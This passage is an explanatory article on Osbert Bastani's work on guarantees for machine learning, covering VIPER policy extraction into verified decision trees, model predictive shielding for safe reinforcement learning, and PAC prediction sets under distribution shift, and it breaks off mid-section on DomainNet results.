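# Osbert Bastani on verifiable reinforcement learning and machine learning with guarantees

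## Bastani's route from program analysis to machine learning, and his case for guarantees

Osbert Bastani is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who works on guarantees for software that contains machine learning. A guarantee here is a mathematical statement about how a system will behave, for example that a controller will never drive a robot into a wall or that a classifier will mislabel at most one image in a hundred. Most machine learning systems have no such guarantee. Engineers train a model, measure its accuracy on data they held back, and release it if the accuracy is high enough. Bastani came to the problem from program analysis, in which researchers work out what a program can do by reasoning about it.

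Bastani earned his doctorate at Stanford under Alex Aiken and then, according to his home page, spent a year as a postdoc at MIT with Armando Solar-Lezama. He joined Penn in 2018 as a research assistant professor, according to his department, Penn CIS. He is now an associate professor and leads trustML@Penn, a research group working at the intersection of programming languages and machine learning. He also describes himself as a member of ASSET, a Penn Engineering centre for safe, explainable and trustworthy AI that opened in the summer of 2022. Rajeev Alur, a colleague and frequent co-author, was the centre's first director and still holds the post.

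### Testing, proof and statistical bounds

Much of Bastani's work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to raise its total score. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps the state of a system to an action. Engineers also call this a controller, and a person can write one by hand. A specification states precisely what the system must do or avoid. Verification means proving that the system meets its specification in every case covered, including cases nobody tried.

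Suppose a robot rolls towards a wall in one-metre steps, and the specification is that its distance from the wall, d, must never fall below zero. Its policy is to advance if d is more than 0.5 metres and otherwise to stop. An engineer tests it from every whole-metre distance from 1 to 100, and it passes each time because it always stops at d = 0. But if it starts at 0.7 metres, it advances and d becomes −0.3, which violates the specification.

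An attempt at proof would have found this immediately. The proof has to rule out any d for which the policy advances and the robot ends up inside the wall, that is, any d with d > 0.5 and d − 1 < 0. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, would find such a d. If the rule were "advance if d is at least 1", the constraints would be d ≥ 1 and d − 1 < 0, which have no solution. A step from any d ≥ 0 would then leave d ≥ 0, and so would every later step, so the robot would stay out of the wall from any of its infinitely many possible starting points.

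Suppose instead that the robot gets d from a neural network that looks at a camera image. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a wall 0.7 metres away, so there is nothing to give the solver. But one can draw images at random from the conditions in which the robot will work and count the network's mistakes. This yields a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the error rate is at most ε. If the network makes no mistake on 299 images, one can state with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that its error rate is at most 1% (ε = 0.01), because a network with a higher error rate would make no mistake on 299 images less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). The network may still make occasional mistakes, and the sample may have been a lucky one. The guarantee also doesn't cover images from other conditions.

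*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop that ASSET hosted and Bastani attended, describes the same tradeoff. Testing gives no formal guarantee. Formal verification does, but it scales badly and often cannot handle "semantic properties", which typically have no formula. Statistical verification is better suited to the uncertainty of learned models, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

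### From programs to neural networks

Bastani's thesis, *Beyond Deductive Inference in Program Analysis* (2017), starts from the problem that a program analysis tool cannot analyse code it doesn't have, such as a closed library, so a person must write annotations describing what that code does. In the abstract, Bastani reports one method that infers these annotations, substantially reducing the manual work, and another that infers which inputs a program accepts, so that random testing finds more bugs.

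Bastani, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars*, describe GLADE, a tool that learns a grammar of a program's valid inputs from a few examples, checking each generalization by running the program. Most random strings are useless as tests because a program that reads XML, for example, rejects them before doing anything worth testing. Starting from the single string `<a>hi</a>`, GLADE might try a rule that the text between the tags can repeat. It runs the program on a few of the new strings this rule allows, such as `<a></a>` and `<a>hihi</a>`, and keeps the rule if the program accepts them all. It drops the rule that the last bracket can repeat, because the program rejects `<a>hi</a>>`. With these grammars, random testing on valid inputs reached up to six times as many new lines of code as two baseline tools.

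GLADE offers no guarantees about the grammars it learns. A proposed generalization such as "this part can repeat" usually adds infinitely many strings, and GLADE checks only a few of them. But older algorithms with theoretical guarantees performed much worse. Bastani and colleagues found that the two most widely studied could not learn even a simple format such as XML. Those algorithms' guarantees assume an oracle that supplies the right counterexamples, which someone who can only run the program does not have. Bastani had therefore seen that a valid guarantee can be useless in practice before he began to offer guarantees for neural networks.

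In the same year he turned constraint solving on image classifiers. The trouble there is adversarial examples, images that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's label. Researchers usually measured robustness by running an attack algorithm and counting its successes. To improve robustness, they added the attack's examples to the training data, trained again, and ran the same attack. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, suspected that this flattered the network, and proposed a measure that doesn't depend on any one attack. The robustness of a network f at an image x is the distance to the nearest image with a different label,

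ρ(f, x) = the smallest ε at which some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where distance means the largest change to any single pixel value. The adversarial frequency is then the share of images for which ρ is at most some threshold. They used 20, on a scale from 0 to 255.

Computing ρ exactly is intractable. The networks use units that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero, so a whole network can be written as linear equations plus one either/or condition per unit, and there are too many combinations of these conditions to search. The method fixes each condition to the case that holds for the original image x. This leaves a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly (about 1.5 seconds an image on the smaller network). However, the search covers only the region around x where the network is linear, and it looks for only one wrong label, the one the network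 ranks second. A nearer adversarial example may lie outside that region or have a different label, so the method can overestimate ρ and understate the frequency.

Even so, it found far more than the existing attack did on LeNet, a network that reads handwritten digits:

| Network | Adversarial frequency, earlier attack | Adversarial frequency, linear program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
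| Retrained on the earlier attack's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on the linear program's examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Retraining the network on examples from the earlier attack cut its adversarial frequency by a quarter, as measured by that same attack. The linear program measured almost no change, because the network had overfit to one attack. A third, faster attack found only one adversarial example among 10,000 test images, which would have made LeNet seem nearly perfect to anyone who relied on it. Retraining with the new method also helped little on a larger network for colour photographs, where Bastani and colleagues measured a drop in adversarial frequency from 61.5% to 59.6%.

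When a neural network is too complex to reason about, researchers can try to replace it with a simpler model. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Hamsa Bastani (2017) approximate an opaque model with a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no questions about single features that ends in an answer. Their algorithm first fits a probability distribution to the training inputs, then grows the tree one question at a time. At each branch, it draws new inputs that would reach that branch, uses the opaque model to label them, and picks the question that best separates the labels. It needs the new inputs because too little of the real data reaches branches more than a few questions down.

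They tried it on a model that predicted diabetes risk from the records of 578 patients. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as nail fungus, as low risk. A physician knew of no medical link and suggested that patients with any diagnosis had seen a doctor recently, who may have recommended preventive measures. The data were consistent with this explanation, since patients in that group with no earlier visits had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that followed the model would have withdrawn preventive care from people who especially needed it. The model was weak, with an F1 score of 0.24, where 1 is perfect. In a test with 46 graduate students, 91% could tell from the tree which parts of the model applied to a given group of patients, compared with 65% who worked from a list of rules.

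Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the extracted tree converges to the one their procedure would build from unlimited data. The theorem doesn't bound how far the tree departs from the model it imitates. On mountain car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the tree chose the same action as the original policy in 81.3% of test states. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a companion paper, ends with the same call for richer input distributions to sample from. Agreement of 81% may be enough for an explanation, but it isn't enough for a proof, because a theorem about the tree would leave open what the policy does in states where the two differ. In 2018, Bastani and two co-authors avoided this problem with an algorithm named VIPER, by discarding the network and using the tree as the controller.

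### Program synthesis, faster code and a course

Bastani's undated *Research Statement* puts trustworthy systems first, but it also describes work on writing software. One line of work concerns neurosymbolic programs, meaning ordinary code that calls learned models as components. Because such a program is never simply right or wrong, the user supplies an objective, such as accuracy on some examples, and an algorithm searches for the program that scores best. For each partial program, the algorithm computes an upper limit on the score that any completion could reach, and it abandons the branch if a finished program already beats that limit. The program it selects is provably the best on the given examples, but this guarantee doesn't extend to new data. Bastani and his co-authors have used this kind of synthesis to write queries over the trajectories that an object tracker extracts from video,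 for instance to find intersections where pedestrians often cross. Another line of work uses language models to speed up code. Training on pairs of slow and fast programs worked poorly because the model couldn't distinguish large improvements from small ones. Including the size of the speedup in the model's input, and then asking for the largest possible speedup, gave a measured average of 5.65 times with CodeLlama-13B, against a baseline of 2.71, but without a guaranteed bound.

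His teaching gives some idea of how much weight he gives AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026), a spring course on trustworthy machine learning that he taught with Alur, lists alignment alongside robustness, uncertainty and interpretability. The tentative schedule has one lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, and one on a related method, direct policy optimization. Robustness and uncertainty each get several. In public he has spoken about more immediate problems. Pappas (2023), in *Penn Engineering's ASSET Center*, quotes him on the need to know how sure a chatbot is of its answer, and on biased outputs, which he called "just as dangerous as those that are uncertain". Searches under his name found no public statement on catastrophic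 risk from AI or on AI regulation.

### The case in four premises

In October 2022 Bastani gave a talk at Penn with the title "Towards Verifiable Machine Learning". The abstract, which PRECISE (2022), another Penn research centre, published, names two strategies. One takes any model as it comes and bounds how often it errs. The other learns models in the form of programs, such as decision trees, that a solver can verify. Read together with the research statement, it gives an argument with four premises, though neither text numbers them:

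1. Learned components will always make some errors.
2. One can bound how often they err.
3. Bounds on the components combine into a bound on the whole system.
4. If the learned component is itself a program, one can prove it correct outright.

The first premise would hold even if today's models improved. Bastani gives the example of a network that detects obstacles for a robot, where nobody can guarantee that it will find every obstacle. A better detector would miss fewer, but there would still be no formula defining "obstacle" to check it against.

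For the second, he has the network return a prediction set, a set of possible answers that contains the true one with high probability. Standard methods assume that the data the model is used on come from the same distribution as the data used to establish the bound. Bastani acknowledges that this assumption often fails, for example when a hospital with different patients adopts a model, and much of his research tries to detect or correct for the difference.

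A system with a single component illustrates the third premise. If the set contains every real obstacle with high probability, and the robot avoids everything in the set, then the robot avoids the real obstacles with at least that probability. With several components, one can add up the error rates. If two components each fail at most 1% of the time, the chance that either fails is at most 2%. With fifty such components, the bound rises to 50%, which is too weak to be much of a guarantee. The research statement describes the extension to general programs as ongoing work.

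The first and fourth premises are compatible only because they concern different kinds of component, though they appear to conflict. A policy that balances a pole on a cart reads four numbers, and known physics determines what happens next, so one can write down the specification and give it to a solver. One can't do this for a camera image. On a real robot, though, the four numbers may well come from a camera and a learned detector. The proof then holds only as often as the detector is right, and that figure has to come from the second and third premises. The next two sections test these premises, beginning with the fourth.

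## Proving a learned controller safe, and checking it while it runs

The fourth premise was that one can prove a learned component correct if it is a program. Reinforcement learning normally produces a neural network, which is hard to verify. Decision trees are easy to verify but harder to train than networks. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama therefore train a network first, copy it into a tree, and verify the tree.

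### Copying a network into a tree

The obvious way to copy a network is to record it at work and fit a tree to the states it visited and the actions it took. This tends to fail because the tree makes small mistakes, which lead it into states that the network never visited and for which the tree has no examples. An older algorithm, DAgger, lets the tree act and records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. VIPER, the algorithm from the 2018 paper, also takes into account how much each state matters. It repeats four steps:

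1. Run the current tree (in the first round, the network itself) and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from the pooled data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight, w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions a.
4. Fit a new tree to this sample with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.

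After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best of the trees.

Q(s, a), the Q-function, is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards. V(s) is the same quantity when the network chooses the first action too. The weight is therefore the reward lost by making the worst possible mistake in s. Suppose that in a game of Pong, the worst move loses 0.1 points when the ball is far away and 10 points when it is about to pass the paddle. The second state is then 100 times as likely to enter the sample. If a small tree has to get either that state or fifty states like the first wrong, DAgger would favor getting the fifty right, since it counts every error equally. Under VIPER's weights, the fifty errors add up to 5 points of lost reward and the single error to 10, so the tree gets the critical state right.

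This made the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the copy can be than the network. Over T steps, the loss in total reward is at most about T times the weighted training error. DAgger's bound has an extra factor, the most reward a single mistake can lose, which can grow with T if one mistake forfeits the rest of the game. But the theorem covers Q-DAgger, a version of the method for policies whose training loss is convex (roughly, one with no false minima where training can get stuck). Fitting a decision tree isn't a convex problem, so VIPER uses a heuristic for that step, and there is no theorem guaranteeing that the tree will play well. This gap matters less because one can measure how well the finished tree plays, and a safety proof applies to that tree however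 it was made.

### The proof for toy Pong

The main proof in the paper is about a toy version of Pong where a ball bounces without friction around a field 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The state consists of two numbers for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The network had 600 neurons, according to Bastani and colleagues' slides, and VIPER copied it into a 31-node tree. Both played perfectly in tests.

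Going beyond tests requires the dynamics, the function that gives the next state from the current state and action. The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, and a bounce only reverses part of its velocity, so the dynamics are piecewise linear. This means the states can be divided into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear equation. The tree also divides the states into regions, with one action in each. Combining the tree with the dynamics gives a piecewise-linear function from each state to the next, which an SMT solver can handle.

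The game can go on forever, so checking any fixed number of steps isn't enough by itself. The proof uses an invariant: a ball that starts in the upper half of the field returns to the upper half within 40 steps. (The ball's vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to go down and come back.) A ball that gets past the paddle never returns. If the invariant holds, then, the player can't lose before the ball is back in the upper half, and from there the same argument applies again. Bastani and colleagues gave the solver Z3 a formula that amounts to this:

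the ball starts in the upper half, *and* each of the next 40 states follows from the one before, *and* the ball is in the upper half in none of them.

Any solution describes a lost game. If there is no solution, the tree never loses.

Z3 found a solution: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that either of two repairs was enough. They could add a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the states where the tree had failed, or lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. After each repair Z3 found no further solutions, and every run took less than 5 seconds. Bastani says that, to the best of his knowledge, this is the first formally verified closed-loop guarantee for a learned policy. A closed-loop guarantee covers how the policy and the game act on each other over time, not just single decisions.

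The original network did not lose from that starting position, so the copying had introduced the fault. Keeping the network would not have been clearly safer, because Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it loses from some other position. The proof applies only to the tree that replaces the network.

The paper's other proofs are weaker. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues didn't have the game's dynamics, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree never loses. Instead, they measured its robustness, as with the image classifiers, by finding the distance to the nearest state in which the tree picks a different action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. They also trained a neural network on the same inputs and checked it with Reluplex, a verification tool for such networks, which took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an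 hour on the fifth. The tree was faster to verify, but robustness doesn't establish that a policy is correct. For example, a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust because its action never changes.

In the cart-pole task, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with a single question was enough for a perfect score, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up. The proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles back to rest. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, despite their perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a tree they could prove stable, they had to copy a classical controller instead of the network, and even then the proof held only for states very close to rest.

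### Whether trees scale

The toy Pong tree has 16 leaves, so over 40 steps the formula has 640 combinations of leaf and step, not counting the bounces. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, nearly 4,900 of them leaves. That tree scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, but Bastani and colleagues do not report proving anything about it.

Smaller trees for such robots do much worse. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, used a simpler method than VIPER to copy networks into trees of at most 1,024 leaves. The cart-pole tree scored 488 out of 500, and the tree for one version of a lunar landing task outscored its network. On half-cheetah, however, the tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, a loss of 44%. VIPER's tree, which was about five times as large, had lost 4%. The comparison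 is rough because the networks were different, but it suggests that a small tree can't control this robot well.

Some researchers think training a tree to copy the network is a mistake, because a small tree can't do everything the network does, and the best small tree may not be the one that resembles the network most. *SPOT* (2025) argues for optimizing the tree's own reward directly. The evidence for this is mixed. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) compares VIPER with SYMPOL, a method that trains trees by gradient descent. SYMPOL scored 500 on cart-pole and VIPER 480. On five grid-world tasks, SYMPOL scored far higher on two, VIPER scored slightly higher on two, and they were nearly level on the fifth. The paper also cites a finding that VIPER's weighting gives no advantage over DAgger when the trees are small enough to read.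 That is hard to reconcile with the tenfold difference on Atari Pong, unless the weighting only helps with larger trees.

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, also warn that a tree copied from a teacher can perform worse than the teacher. Their method trains a program directly. For cart-pole, it found a single if-statement that pushes left if a weighted sum of the four state variables is positive and right otherwise. This program gets the maximum score of 500.

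At most, this counts against VIPER as the way to get the program. It doesn't count against the fourth premise, because a solver can check a directly trained program as easily as an extracted one. The harder problem for the premise is that on difficult tasks the programs that perform well are large, and nobody in these comparisons proves that the large ones are safe.

### Programs other than trees

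Bastani has also worked on policies written as more general programs. A program can contain a loop, so a policy that has learned to repeat a manoeuvre a few times may still work when the task needs many more repetitions. Bastani reports that such policies generalize more robustly to situations outside their training. He has also used programs for communication between agents, and says their advantage is that people can interpret them. Others have since tried to verify learned communication policies. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copies the policies of communicating agents into decision trees with about 1,800 to 4,200 internal nodes each.

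Another line of work keeps the neural networks and uses a program to combine them. A proof about driving on one road doesn't carry over to the next, so Bastani, Alur and their co-authors trained a separate small network for each type of road segment, such as a straight or a turn. They then proved that each network gets the car through its segment and leaves it in a state where the next network's proof applies. A car that starts in a state covered by the first network's proof will therefore drive safely on any road made of these segments.

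Combining guarantees this way is much better than adding up error rates, because a proof has no error rate to add, so the fiftieth segment is as safe as the first. But the proof covers only roads made of the verified segments, so it doesn't apply to a road with a lorry parked on it.

### Checking each action as it comes

To prove a policy safe in advance, one has to consider every state it might reach, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The positions of all the obstacles are variables too. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, avoids this by checking only the state the robot is about to enter. The learned policy can be any neural network. Alongside it runs a backup policy, a simple policy such as braking that keeps the system safe from certain states. A state is recoverable if the backup policy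 can get from it to safety within a fixed number of steps without leaving the safe region on the way. At every step, the shield does the following:

1. Simulate the learned policy's action to find the next state.
2. Simulate the backup policy from that state to find out whether it is recoverable.
3. If it is, take the learned action. If not, take the backup policy's action.

For example, a car travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The shield checks the learned policy's action every 0.1 seconds, in which time the car covers 2 metres. At 43 metres from the wall, the learned action is to keep going. This would bring the car to 41 metres, where it could still stop in time, so the shield allows it. At 41 metres, the learned action is again to keep going. This would bring the car to 39 metres, too close to stop, so the shield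 brakes now and the car can stop a metre from the wall. The learned policy regains control as soon as one of its actions passes the check.

The simulation has to be long enough for the car to stop. If it covered only 3 seconds, the car could not stop before it ended from any speed above 15 m/s, so those speeds would not count as recoverable, and the car would be just as safe but slower.

The proof of safety is a short induction. The robot starts in a recoverable state, and if its current state is recoverable, so is the next one. The shield takes the learned action only when it leads to a recoverable state. Otherwise it takes the backup action, and a robot following a successful recovery is still recoverable one step later. Every state the robot reaches is therefore recoverable, and every recoverable state is safe.

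The induction doesn't depend on how the learned policy works, which is the method's main appeal. Most of the backup policy can be a neural network too, because the shield simulates it before relying on it. Only the last part, which holds the robot at rest once it has stopped, needs a proof in advance.

The induction holds only if the simulation matches reality. Bastani assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, that perception is accurate, and that the robot starts in a state where the backup policy is certain to keep it safe. In the example, the shield needs the correct distance to the wall, 43 metres. If that distance comes from a camera, the proof also requires a bound on how often the camera is wrong, which Bastani's later work on shielding from images provides. If the obstacle were a pedestrian instead of a wall, the dynamics would also have to include where the pedestrian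 will walk.

Bastani tested the method on a cart-pole whose task was to move right without letting the pole tilt too far. On runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe without a shield and got further than it did with one. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded one was safe 100% of the time. This is good evidence that a policy can fail badly when conditions change a little, and that a shield can prevent such failures. However, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this experiment, because part of the check replaces the cart-pole's equations with a polynomial approximation. Bastani acknowledges that this loses the theoretical guarantee, but he found that safety held in practice.

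### Shields for a less predictable world

Later versions relax the assumptions one at a time. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, allow for random disturbances such as wind. One simulation of the backup policy is then not enough to show that a state is recoverable, so they run many and draw a box around the states reached at each time step. The boxes form a tube, and a state counts as recoverable if the whole tube is safe and ends in a region where the robot can stay. With enough simulations, the real robot will stay in the tube with high probability.

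For a state with four variables, Li and Bastani's formula requires about 600,000 simulations for 99% confidence that the robot leaves the box at a given time step at most 1% of the time. They used 1,500 in the experiments, which raises that 1% limit to 16%. They also computed the tube once, from a single starting state, and reused it everywhere, and they estimated the final region by sampling. They say these shortcuts break the guarantee, so the evidence that the shielded robots are safe comes from tests. The robots stayed safe in all of them but reached the goal about 20% less often in the hardest one. Even without the shortcuts, the theorem wouldn't guarantee safety forever, because there is a small chance at every step of a gust too strong to recover from.

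Another complaint is that braking is safe but stops the robot from making progress. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original shield could get worse with training. As the learned policy got better at heading straight for the goal, obstacles blocked it more often and the shield kept stopping it. Their version searches a few steps ahead for a safe action that also makes progress, such as steering round the obstacle, and uses the backup policy if it finds none. It needed the shield 76% less often and earned 29% more reward. It still assumes a perfect deterministic model, and the search took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimized code, during which the car in the example would have travelled 8 metres.

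*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) learns the dynamics from experience instead of relying on a known model. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction, produces a region that should contain the next state, and the shield checks the whole region. By the end of training, the method was safe in 100% of runs in all ten test environments. Some violations occurred early in training, when a learning robot most needs a shield, because the model's margins of error were not yet reliable. The method also requires someone to supply a backup policy and a region where that policy is known to be safe, which is difficult without knowing something about the dynamics.

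On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield ensured safety but was of no use, because it intervened at every step and the learned policy never acted. The robot never fell and collected the full bonus for staying upright. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the quality of the backup policy and the small size of its verified region, and calls finding larger regions for such robots an open challenge.

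### Where the model of the world comes from

Every proof in this section starts from a description of how the world behaves and applies only to what that description covers. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had a solver and an obvious specification, but they didn't have a description of the game's dynamics, even though the game is simple.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bastani did not co-author, proposes the same kind of proof on a vastly larger scale. Dalrymple and colleagues want high-stakes AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In toy Pong, these are the equations for the ball, the requirement that it never gets past the paddle, and Z3. For a general AI system, the world model might have to cover human bodies or the economy, and the specification might have to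 define harm. Deciding who writes the specification, and checking that it matches what they meant, is a separate problem. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people can't write a world model by hand for systems this complex, and suggest that AI could write much of it, preferably as code that experts can audit.

They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct but becomes weak over many steps. For a car that acts ten times a second with a model that is wrong once in a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for one minute is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%.

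They also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it could, accurate models must be possible. But a planner only has to predict what will happen if it follows its plan, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do, which takes a much better model.

They also reply that any approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model they are at least written down. This seems right. Anyone can read the list of assumptions behind Bastani's shields, for example, and see that it doesn't include pedestrians. But a written assumption can still be false, and if part of the model is learned from data, someone has to measure how often it is wrong.

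## Bounding how often a model is wrong

When a neural network labels a photograph "dog" with 90% confidence, it has a 10% chance of being wrong only if it is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Neural networks are usually overconfident. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020), which Bastani co-wrote, reports an average gap of 4.8 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in ResNet101, an image classifier. Rescaling the confidences on separate data, a standard remedy, cut the gap to 1.7 points but came with no guarantee. The paper's method sorts images into 20 groups by confidence and computes an interval for the accuracy in each group, and with high probability all 20 intervals contain their group's true accuracy.

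Such intervals can help decide when a fast model is good enough. Park and colleagues ran a fast network first and used a slow one only when the fast one wasn't confident enough. They allowed the error rate to rise by at most two percentage points. It rose from 22.3% to 23.3%, and computation fell by 32%.

For most purposes, though, Bastani prefers prediction sets, because a robot's planning software can easily avoid every obstacle in a set but would have to be modified to plan with probabilities. The usual way to build the sets is conformal prediction, which guarantees a chosen coverage, such as 90%. This figure is an average over both inputs and calibration sets, the labelled examples used to set up the method. But a hospital calibrates only once. If half of all hospitals drew examples that gave them 95% coverage and the other half drew examples that gave them 85%, the average would be 90%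 and the guarantee would hold, even though half the hospitals had more errors than they expected. A PAC guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 is stricter, because it gives each hospital at most a 5% chance of coverage below 90%.

### The 2020 algorithm

Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, again with Bastani, build sets with a PAC guarantee for any network that outputs probabilities. ("Confidence set" is their term for a prediction set.) The algorithm works as follows:

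1. Calibrate the trained network by fitting a single number that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme.
2. Take n new labelled examples and record the probability the network gives to the true label of each.
3. Find the largest number of misses, k, for which the chance of k or fewer misses in n examples would be below δ if the true error rate were ε. In symbols, the sum of C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ from i = 0 to k must be less than δ.
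4. Set the threshold as high as possible while missing at most k of the n true labels.
5. For a new input, return every label whose probability reaches the threshold.

The guarantee holds even though the algorithm chooses the threshold after looking at the data. Raising the threshold can only remove labels from the sets, so the error rate can only go up. One borderline threshold therefore has an error rate of exactly ε, and the algorithm fails only if it picks a higher one. This can happen only if the sets at the borderline threshold miss the correct label on k or fewer of the n examples, which has a probability below δ.

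The simplest case is k = 0, where the condition becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ < δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, this first holds at n = 1,146. With fewer examples, the algorithm can't certify any threshold. At δ = 0.05, 299 examples were enough. Making an unlucky sample 5,000 times less likely therefore takes less than four times as many examples.

Park and colleagues tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, with the same ε and δ and n = 20,000. The formula then allows about 140 misses, or 0.7%. They also tried a standard bound from learning theory based on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. Here that bound adds about 3.5 percentage points to the measured error, so it couldn't certify an error rate of at most 1% even with no misses, and they got no valid sets from it. It would need about 270,000 examples to certify 1% with no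 misses.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the network being accurate. AlexNet, an older classifier, mislabels 48% of the test images, but its prediction sets missed the true label only 0.66% of the time. A less accurate network produces larger sets. The sets were also much larger for images that ResNet labelled wrongly, so a large set is a useful sign that the network's label may be wrong.

In the half-cheetah test, the network had to predict the path of a simulated running robot over its next 20 time steps. It predicts one step at a time with a margin of error, and each prediction starts from an uncertain state, so Park and colleagues added up the margins along the path. They then calibrated on 5,000 runs. The resulting region contains the whole path at least 99% of the time, again with δ = 0.00001. Using the network's own probabilities alone did not reliably keep the error rate below 1%.

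The algorithm exceeded its 10% limit once, on one of two small regression datasets, where the sets missed 12.5% of the answers. Park and colleagues attribute this to their choice of δ = 0.05, which allows one such failure in twenty.

### Coverage is an average over inputs

A 98% guarantee holds on average across inputs, so some inputs can have a lower chance of getting a correct set. Park and colleagues used oxygen alarms from 100 patients about a year old at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where frequent false alarms tire the staff. Their system silences an alarm if the prediction set for that alarm contains only the label "false". With a 98% guarantee (ε = 0.02), it silenced 176 of 630 false alarms and 13 of 187 real ones. Those 13 are about 7% of the real alarms, compared with the 2% error rate allowed across all alarms.

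Thirteen errors in 817 alarms is 1.6%, which is within the limit. But the system silenced 7% of the real alarms, and of all the alarms it silenced, 7% were real. Park and colleagues write that a silenced alarm is false with probability at least 1 − ε, or 98%. That doesn't follow from their theorem, which averages over all alarms, including the many that the system doesn't silence. A nurse who relied on the 98% figure would overestimate how often silenced alarms are false, since the rate here was 93%.

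In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe a guarantee for each input as very strong and hard to ensure in practice. Their method can give separate guarantees for chosen groups of inputs, but only if someone knows in advance which groups matter.

### When the data change

These guarantees no longer hold if the inputs in use stop resembling the calibration data. To check for such a shift, Bastani proposes training a classifier to tell the two kinds of input apart. If it can do so reliably, the inputs have shifted. Failure doesn't rule out a shift, because the classifier may not be good enough to find it.

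In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Importance weights can correct for this. The weight of an input x is w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is how common x is in use and p(x) is how common it was in calibration. Suppose half the calibration images show driving at night, but 90% of the images in use do. Night images then have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and day images 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The algorithm keeps each calibration image with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, so it keeps every night image and one day image in nine. Of 1,000 images, about 556 remain, 90% of them taken at night, and the 2020 algorithm can run on those.

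Nobody knows the weights for real images, but the classifier used to detect a shift can also estimate them. If it was trained on equal numbers of both kinds and gives an image a 25% chance of coming from the calibration data, the weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. These estimates can be wrong, so Park and colleagues sort the images into ten groups and compute an interval for the weight in each. They then assume the worst case, using the highest weight in a group's interval for images that the sets miss and the lowest for images they cover.

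They tested this on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in 345 categories and six styles. They calibrated on all six styles and then used the model on one, with a limit of 10% on misses:

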